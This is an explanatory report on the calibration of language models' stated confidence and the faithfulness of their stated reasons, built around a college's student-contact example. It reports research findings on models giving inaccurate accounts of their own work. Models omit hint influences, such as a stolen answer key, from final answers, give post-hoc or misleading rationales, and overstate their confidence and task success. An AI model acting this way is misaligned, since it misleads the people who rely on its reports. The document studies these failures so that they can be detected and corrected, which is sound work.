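Token probabilities are the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. They don't depend on how the model describes its own confidence, but reading them requires access that companies often withhold for their leading models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. They also become nearly useless after step-by-step reasoning. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, whether or not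 it is correct. Michael and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence on GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence was about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, often slightly better, and the token probabilities tended to be higher.

A variant called P(True) measures confidence as the probability the model gives to the word "True" when shown an answer and asked whether it is true. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief*, right answers generally scored higher than wrong ones.

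The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the replies agree. *From Sampling to Cognition*, by Li, He and colleagues, says that calibration research usually uses the share of right answers over repeated samples as a stand-in for a model's confidence. The college doesn't yet know the right answers, so it could only count agreement. The method needs only the model's text replies, but ten samples for each of 1,000 students means 10,000 queries. Agreement also shows only that the model is consistent. If the model treats any fall in attendance as a warning sign, all ten replies about Dana will wrongly recommend contact, and the method will report 100% confidence.

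Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models from six companies answered 41 questions using a folder of financial documents. They tended to be right and wrong on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43 between pairs. On 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong, more than half of the models were wrong. A provisional re-marking of the answers cut these figures to 0.21 and 14%, so the errors overlap, but the extent is uncertain.

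Asking a model about something other than its confidence can matter as much as changing the method. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares questions about confidence with questions about ability and effort. On its standard tasks, the GPT model's estimates were 11 points above its accuracy when it was asked about confidence and 1.5 points above when it was asked about effort. The confidence question worked better for the Claude model, whose estimates were 2.5 points too low with that question and 17 points too low with the effort question. On the hard tasks, all twelve models overestimated their accuracy when asked about confidence, by 20 to 63 points.

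### More confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence figure also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this with six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. For each question, they placed the four options one at a time in either the model's earlier reply or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right.

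| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answers | Extra calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Words | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

These are averages over the six models, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" comes from the last row. The paper calls the effect ownership bias. Its size varied widely between models. With percentages, Llama 3.1 70B rated its own answers 1.5 points higher, and Qwen3 30B rated them 35 points higher. The average gap was in the same direction on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without options. A smaller check on GPT-5.2, a commercial model, found gaps of 11 points for percentages and 22 for words.

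In the main test, the model's "own" answers included options it would never have chosen, because the researchers put every option into its reply in turn. Three in four of these answers were wrong, so anything that lowers confidence across the board would improve calibration. There is some evidence of a more useful effect. One group of wrong answers got confidence figures near zero when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's. But the figures for right and wrong answers mostly overlapped. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore seems likely to correct the general level of confidence, and less likely to help an adviser identify which decisions to double-check.

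The remedy follows from the experiment. The college first gets the model's decision. It then opens a new conversation, pastes the student's record and the decision into its own message, and asks how likely the decision is to be right. This takes one more query per student and no retraining.

The model might now defer to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that deference was not the stronger effect in their test, because answers from the user received lower confidence figures, not higher ones. Some deference could still have been present, and their prompts gave the models little to defer to, since the user's message presented an answer without claiming to believe it. An adviser who writes "I think Dana needs a call, how sure are you?" does claim to believe it. *Not One Belief* is mildly reassuring here, since it found that P(True) barely moved when the user agreed with the model's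 answer and changed mainly when a rival answer contradicted it. The safest wording is probably "Proposed decision: contact", with no indication of who proposed it.

The college can also check for deference by asking about each option in a separate conversation. Suppose the model gives 80% when the proposed decision is "contact" and 45% when it is "no contact". Only one of the two can be right, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 125%. Either deference or plain overconfidence could produce the extra 25 points. Dividing 80 by 125 gives 64%, which is a better estimate than 80%. Michael and colleagues used the same division when a model's probabilities for a set of options didn't add up to 1.

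In the MMLU test, the totals for four options ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they were the user's. The totals should be 100%, so the remedy only partly fixed the problem. A good calibration score may not reveal what remains, since Matta, Naphade and Zou find in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that widely used confidence estimates break the rules of probability even when they appear well calibrated. Another easy check is to reword the question. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that researchers should also test confidence estimates under changes of wording.

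### Confidence before the attempt

A confidence figure given in advance can spare people the consequences of a failure only if the model acts on it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested both how accurate models' figures are and whether models act on them. They first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

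The researchers then turned the tasks into contracts. A model saw nine contracts in a row, and for each one it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so *C* and *M* from the last section are equal and the threshold is 0.5. The researchers picked tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every one. A model that correctly predicted every outcome could earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

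The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated. They accepted contracts when those probabilities made accepting worthwhile, with some extra caution about losses. But the probabilities were too high, so the models took on work they then failed. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and by the fifth contract was accepting about half of the offers, which raised its profit. It had mostly become more reluctant to accept contracts. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it got no better at ranking the tasks.

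In this setting, stated confidence was a good guide to what a model would do, but the link is weaker elsewhere. The last section described small models whose decisions often contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply, and Wang and colleagues find that models respond little when penalties change. Newer models may be more consistent. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source, and finds that verdicts match stated confidence better in GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro than in their predecessors.

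More information often doesn't improve a model's estimate. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software and asked for their probability of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than a review afterwards, although the differences weren't always significant.

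People seem to handle this better than older models do. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and four chatbots to predict how well they would do on trivia, American football results, the Academy Awards and a drawing-recognition game, and then to estimate how well they had done. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account of the study, that both groups were overconfident beforehand and that only the people adjusted afterwards. Google's Gemini expected to recognise about 10 of 20 drawings, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated its score at 14.4. The results are weak evidence about the models that a college would use now, because the researchers collected the data over two years and the chatbots included ChatGPT-4 and a version of Gemini that was still called Bard when the study began.

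### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

An average can hide large errors in opposite directions. Across six sets of questions, the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were clearly overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, but almost all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

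Those sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval to isolate difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It then gives the probability that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The task ranges from easy at 20 years to hard at one year.

LifeEval has another advantage. Nobody could tell whether the model's 90% for Dana was overconfident, because each student either needs contact or doesn't. In LifeEval the correct probability for every single answer comes from US government life tables:

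$$P(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

Here *k* is the model's guess, *r* is the permitted error in years, *a* is the age already reached and *s* is the sex. *S*ᵢ is the chance that a person of that sex who has reached age *a* lives to age *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age.

For guesses within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, it was 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without a general bias toward overconfidence. If confidence changes less than accuracy as tasks get harder or easier, it will be too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones.

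The averages cover very different models. On LifeEval as a whole, the five reasoning models were close to calibrated, with stated confidence of 53.5% and accuracy of 54.2%. The six chat models had stated confidence of 66.5% and accuracy of 52.8%. The test is also unusual, since the models may have seen the life tables in training and the prompt, unlike a student's record, makes it clear how hard the question is.

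*Blind Spots* (2026) shows that estimates made before a task also adjust too little to difficulty. All the models lowered their predictions on the harder of its two sets of computer tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2's overconfidence rose from 13 points on the easier set to 15 on the harder one, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 38 to 41.

The invented results for the college show a similar split, so subtracting the average overconfidence from every figure would improve "contact, 90%" but worsen "no contact, 90%", which was already about right.

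### Tests on newer models

Most of the models above have successors, and tests published since July 2026 show large differences between companies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small recent model, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. One volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

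Sánchez's test with financial documents shows a sharper contrast between companies. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged about 92%, and 89% of its answers were right. It was more overconfident in the middle of its range, where 20 answers with an average confidence of 86% were right 65% of the time. The automatic marker rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

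*AgentTime* (2026) finds the same difference in how models rate finished programs. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overestimated how its programs would score on hidden tests, and predicted scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, typically by more than 10 points. But on one very large program both models overestimated, guessing around 70% when the actual scores were 7% and 14.5%.

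Forecasts about research problems were much further off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. Removing those that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle 62% of these, but it settled nine, or 10%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time.

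Part of that gap may come from how the list was made, since a model that picks problems by its own estimates tends to pick ones it has overestimated. The ranking was still useful, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the people who had written various texts. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more, so even a low figure could be worth acting on. The researchers separately asked Claude Opus 5.5 how well it knew each author. It identified 92% of the stories by authors it said it knew well, and under 2% of the texts by people it said it didn't know at all. Asking about familiarity works when the subject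 is someone the model could have read about, so it wouldn't help with Dana.

### Where the overconfidence comes from

Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much this second stage, instruction tuning, changes calibration, using the token probabilities of the answer letters in MMLU. The average calibration error of the six base models rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after instruction tuning, although accuracy also rose by 3.7 points. Adding the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns, raised the error to 0.22.

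One explanation is how developers reward good answers. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct. A language model trained on those scores learns to sound sure. Michael and colleagues suspect that the preference starts with people, who may like replies that sound certain.

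Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base models to state a percentage for each option, the average calibration error was already 0.39, and tuning with the chat format raised it to 0.61. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, offers a reason: a model learns from text how people express confidence, but the text doesn't record how often those people were right. This may also explain the round numbers. The underconfident Claude models show that a tuned assistant doesn't have to be overconfident, though we can't tell from the tests what Anthropic did differently.

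### Correcting the figure

The easiest fix is to make the model consider rival answers before it states its confidence. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions, with and without a list containing the right answer and plausible wrong ones, and found that the list can substantially reduce miscalibration. Some of that gain comes from making the question easier, since the right answer is on the list. The college's question already lists "contact" and "no contact", so the model could consider rival explanations instead. Before giving a figure for Dana, it could list other causes of a fall in attendance, such as a timetable clash, a new job or an illness. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, a related prompt that told the agent to look for bugs in its work produced the best calibrated estimates.

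A more dependable repair is to keep the model's figures and change what they mean. The college takes last year's scored decisions, groups them by reply, and replaces each stated figure with the share of students in that group who turned out to need contact. With the invented results from the first section, this gives:

| Model's reply | Chance of need implied by the reply | Share who needed contact |
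|---|---|---|
| Contact, 90% | 90% | 43% (100 of 235) |
| Contact, 60% | 60% | 26% (75 of 290) |
| No contact, 60% | 40% | 5% (10 of 210) |
| No contact, 90% | 10% | 6% (15 of 265) |

Suppose the college's threshold is 0.2, with *C* = 1 and *M* = 4. Taken literally, "no contact, 60%" implies a 40% chance of need, which is above the threshold, so the adviser would call those 210 students as well as the 525 for whom the model recommended contact. The loss would be 550 from unneeded calls and 60 from missed needs, or 610 in total. With the corrected figures, the adviser would call only the 525, and the loss would fall to 450. At a threshold of 0.8, an adviser using the corrected figures would call no one, and so would avoid the loss calculated in the last section for an adviser who trusts the 90%.

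These savings are slightly overstated because the correction was worked out and tested on the same 1,000 decisions. The staff should work it out on one set of old cases and test it on another. Each group also has to be large enough. With 235 decisions, the 43% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. With 20, it would be uncertain by about 22 points, which is too much to show that the true figure is well above 0.2.

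When there are too few cases to correct each group separately, statisticians fit a curve instead. The most common one, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every stated probability *p* by a constant *T*:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *T* = 2, a stated 90% becomes 75% and a stated 60% becomes 55%. A figure above 50% stays above 50% however large *T* is, so temperature scaling cannot turn the college's 90% into 43%. The model is too confident and also recommends contact too readily. Correcting the second problem requires adding a constant to the right-hand side so that all the figures can shift towards "no contact".

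In Khaitan and colleagues' data, the model solved 3 of the 61 conjectures for which its forecast was below 70%, and 6 of the other 26. Replacing its forecasts with these success rates, 5% and 23%, would cut the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.086. Forecasting 10% for every conjecture would cut it to 0.093, so nearly all the improvement comes from lowering the forecasts overall rather than from the information they contain about individual conjectures.

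Rescaling can't add information that the figures lack. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost the same confidence to every answer in Sánchez's test, so the corrected figure would be about 83% each time and wouldn't help the reader decide which answers to check. The college should also recalculate the correction after every model update, and probably for each new intake. A new version of the model may use the scale differently, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* points to evidence that a model's self-assessment gets worse when the cases change.

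Developers can go further and reward calibration during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning often pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing and there is no reason to admit doubt. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work by Damani and colleagues and by Leng and colleagues showing that calibration can worsen under such training. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

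$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence that the model states. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating lowers it. That highest expected reward is *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The *y* at the front is needed because, with the penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0%.

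A college that rents a commercial model can't retrain it like this, but a developer may offer it one that has been. The college should then ask what the improved figure adds to what it already knows. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses a Brier-based reward to train small agents on simulated household tasks. Before that training, the agents' confidence during repeated attempts at the same task separated success from failure with an area of about 0.65, while counting the steps the agent had taken gave between 0.68 and 0.75.

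## Asking for reasons and judging what they are worth

The model's reasons might show the adviser what to ask Dana on the phone, or whether the model misread her record, which a percentage can't do. The model wrote that falling attendance is an early sign of withdrawal. That sentence might describe the process that led to the recommendation, or it might be an argument the model composed afterwards to fit a recommendation it had already reached. The adviser could also ignore where the sentence came from and treat it as information to check, since the register shows whether Dana's attendance fell, and last year's records show how many students with a similar fall went on to leave.

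A reason the model gives can be true even if it isn't what led to the answer. Suppose the model recommended contact because of Dana's postcode but cited her falling attendance. Her attendance did fall, so an adviser who checked the register would find nothing wrong. Researchers call reasons faithful if they reflect what produced the answer. They can't establish this by reading the reasons, so they change the question or the reasoning and see how the answer is affected. Most of their tests use the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

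### Changing something the reasons leave out

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to add a detail that shouldn't affect its answer, then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasons acknowledge the detail's influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with one pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that option, that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from a stolen answer key. Written hints like these made a model switch to the wrong option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

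The models acknowledged what had influenced their answers in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% and an answer they had supposedly given earlier 35.5%. College staff are much more likely to mention a colleague's opinion or an earlier reply in a prompt than a stolen answer key, so the influences they might add by accident are the ones the models disclosed least often.

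These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young's other scoring method counted any mention of the hint and had a panel of models judge only the remaining cases. By that method, the acknowledgement rate was 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. The tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present their answer as depending on that opinion.

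The adviser normally sees only the final answer, where disclosure was much rarer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt only asked them to select an option, so some final answers may have contained hardly any reasons.

The college can run a similar test by changing Dana's postcode and asking the model several times with each postcode, because its replies vary. If the recommendation depends on the postcode but the model gives only attendance as its reason, it has left out something that affected the recommendation. *Position* describes the converse test, which is to change whatever factor the model gave as decisive. If the staff set Dana's attendance back to 90% and the model still recommends contact, the fall in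 attendance wasn't decisive.

### Cutting the reasoning short and planting a sentence

Researchers can also remove or alter the chain of thought. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including asking for the answer without reasoning, replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, and inserting errors. If the answer stays the same in every case, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

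Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used both cutting and planting to follow decisions as they formed. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, reasoning before each move. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision, added an ending that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to moving left, right, up and down.

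Over 1,276 decisions, the average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the favoured move stopped changing 49% of the way through. In 753 of the decisions, the model stated its choice at an identifiable point in the text. The answers it gave when forced to choose partway through had almost always settled before that point, typically about 520 tokens (short pieces of text) earlier. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work showing that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

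That makes the second half look like an argument composed afterwards, although the researchers could identify the settling point only in hindsight. A model that had settled could still change its move if the text continued differently. To test this, they chose 240 points in the reasoning and inserted each of three sentences separately at every point, which gave 720 forced choices. The first sentence said that the model's second-favourite move was correct, the second supported its favourite, and the third was neutral and named no move. The table shows how often the first sentence made the second-favourite move the new favourite, at the 201 points where the second-favourite wasn't the move the model eventually made.

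| Probability of the eventual move before planting | Choices that switched to the planted move |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

The neutral sentence changed the favoured move only 9.6% of the time, so the effect came mainly from the planted sentence's content. The model switched less often when its confidence, measured by token probabilities, was higher (correlation −0.42). Part of this pattern arises because confidence is higher late in the reasoning, when the planted sentence has less effect. After the researchers allowed for the sentence's position, the correlation shrank to −0.18.

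*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning necessary if disturbing it changes the answer, and uses this to distinguish real reasoning from rationalisation. By that standard, gpt-oss-20b was using its reasoning. But the planted sentence only asserted that another move was correct, without giving evidence, and it still overturned most choices that the model held with at least 95% confidence. Text can therefore change a decision without being a good reason for it. The planted sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an adviser's remark would sway the model.

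The gap in the paper's title is a separate measurement of whether a move fits what the model seems to know. The researchers estimated the model's belief *q* about its situation from its internal activity, and the value *g* it placed on each situation from its past choices. Write *s*ₐ for the situation that move *a* leads to from *s*. The gap for a chosen move *a* is

$$R=\max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[g(s_{a'})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\bigl[g(s_{a})\bigr],$$

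which is the expected value lost by not making the best move given that belief. In the paper's worked example, moving right is worth 2.47 and moving up 3.95, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48. The average gap fell from 0.47 without reasoning to 0.27 with it, so reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs. These estimates are rough. After reasoning, the fitted values predicted only 45% of moves in new situations, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

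More direct evidence comes from asking the model about its surroundings. In three decisions that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. In a larger set of decisions, the favoured move changed 682 times during the reasoning, but the model's answers about its surroundings became either more or less accurate in only 14 of those cases, so the model rarely changed its move because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. A model might likewise report Dana's steady marks correctly and still recommend a call, even though the marks count against it.

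### Arguing for a side and then rating it

Asking a model to argue a case before it gives a percentage may raise the percentage. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, studied this in 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win each debate, so calibrated estimates must average 50%.

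The models' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches, when neither side had seen the other's case, to 83.3% after the final ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with at least 75% confidence. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong for any single debate, because each model rated itself before reading its opponent's latest speech and so the two had different information. But that difference can't explain an average of 83.3%.

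Differences in ability can't explain the rise in confidence either. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their opponent was equally capable, their average confidence that they would win still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The models also wrote private notes explaining their figures, but the notes weren't always faithful. Among notes that contained a number, 9% to 20% disagreed with the stated figure, depending on the version of the experiment.

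The study had no comparison group of models that read the speeches without making any, so it can't separate the effect of writing an argument from the effect of having a side to defend. The models it tested also date from early 2025 or before. Its results are still a good reason to distrust a percentage that follows a one-sided case. Asking "Why should we call Dana?" gives the model a side to defend, as the debate did. The ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found is another reason to ask for the percentage in a new conversation.

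Asking a model to argue against its decision is more promising. One of Prasad and Nguyen's prompts told models to think through both why they would win and why their opponent could. Their confidence then rose only from 67% to 70% during the debate. The prompt prevented most of the increase but didn't remove the models' initial overconfidence.

An opposing argument can also improve the decision itself. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and the debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with over 90% confidence. That figure isn't a net gain, because it leaves out any right answers that the debate made wrong. Confidence usually rose when one model persuaded the other, and it didn't fall when a model stood by its answer. A college that has two models argue about Dana should therefore use the debate to make the decision but get the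 percentage some other way.

### What explanations do to the reader

Reasons also affect the adviser who reads them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

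The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. Their area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone.

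The wording did help when it matched the model's token probabilities, so that a low-probability answer came with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ratings where the two matched. In those ratings, readers' confidence was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, because most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model even when they suspected a mistake.

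Two experiments by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest that explanations are more useful to a reader who can check them. In one, 27 people solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing panel. They were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing a model's answer. Also seeing the model's explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

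The other experiment used logic problems from a law school admission test, with 20 people in each group. The researchers chose ten problems, six of which the model had solved. People who saw only the model's answers were right 48.5% of the time, and people who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time, which was better than the model's own 60%. Those who saw the explanations corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes, still less than half, while those who saw only the answers corrected 27.5%.

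This is probably because people can check an argument about a logic problem against the problem itself, while a description of shapes is hard to compare with a picture. An adviser with Dana's record open can just as easily check a claim about her attendance. The claim that falling attendance is an early sign of withdrawal is harder to check on the spot, so a confident paragraph about it may only make the adviser more certain.

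### Using reasons that may not be faithful

A decision can be right even if its stated reasons are unfaithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how far answers depend on reasoning steps that shouldn't logically support them. Models were less certain of their answers when this dependence was greater, but it was not consistently linked to whether the answers were right. An adviser who notices that the model left the postcode out of its stated reasons has found a problem with the process, but still has to work out whether Dana needs a call.

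How much this matters depends on what an explanation is for. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that accurate predictions and a plausible rationale are not enough to explain a decision. It also presents the opposing view that people's accounts of their own decisions are also selective and sometimes composed afterwards, so models may be no worse. Another opposing view is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or contest a decision. This second view suits the college better, as long as the rationale contains something specific enough to contest.

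There is also evidence that explanations tell readers something about the process. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave a company. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar record, both with and without seeing its explanation. The records differed in at most two features on most of the tasks. The measure is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

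$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, explanations that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

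Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men, so someone who had read only the first reply would have wrongly thought that it followed this principle.

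The college can get more out of the model's reasons by checking each one. Suppose 60 of last year's students had steady marks and a similar fall in attendance, and six of them needed contact. That is a rate of 0.1, half the college's threshold of 0.2, so the model's reason would be true of Dana's record but would not justify a call. A second model could do the checking, but automated judges can give high scores to fluent recommendations that nobody needed.

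### Decision first or reasons first

A model's reasons can produce its decision only if they come first, and putting them first often changes the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) had three models answer as survey respondents about affordable housing near their homes. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the ones they made without being asked to explain.

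| Model | Choice first, then explanation | Explanation first, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% |

Asking for the explanation first changed between 21% and 35% of the choices, but not all of those changes are due to the reasons. When the choice comes first, any mismatch must come from the altered instructions or from chance, and Phi-4 already had a 21% mismatch rate in that case. With the explanation first, Gemma became less supportive of the housing on average, while Phi-4's changes for and against it largely cancelled out.

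An opinion survey has no right answers, so it can't show whether a model should explain before or after it decides. On documents with known answers, *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found that the order made a significant difference to GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of deciding first, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that explanations given before the decision were no more faithful than those given after it. The length of the explanation can also matter. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices about risky gambles closer to those of a rational economic agent, while a full mathematical explanation often moved them back.

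*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models wrote more about duties when they reasoned before choosing in a moral dilemma, and more about consequences when they explained their choice afterwards. Yet the models that reasoned first more often chose to save the larger group, which weighing consequences would usually favour.

The best argument for putting evidence first comes from *DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models revise a conclusion when a new fact weakens it. The standard version asks whether the conclusion still holds, then whether the new fact strengthened or weakened it. When the questions were reversed, most of the six models tested became worse at judging the fact's effect, apparently because they had been inferring it from the answer they had just given. One model usually stuck to its conclusion, and doing so made it worse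 at recognising that the new fact had weakened that conclusion. If the college asks for a decision about Dana and then asks how her steady marks bear on it, the model may infer the second answer from the first.

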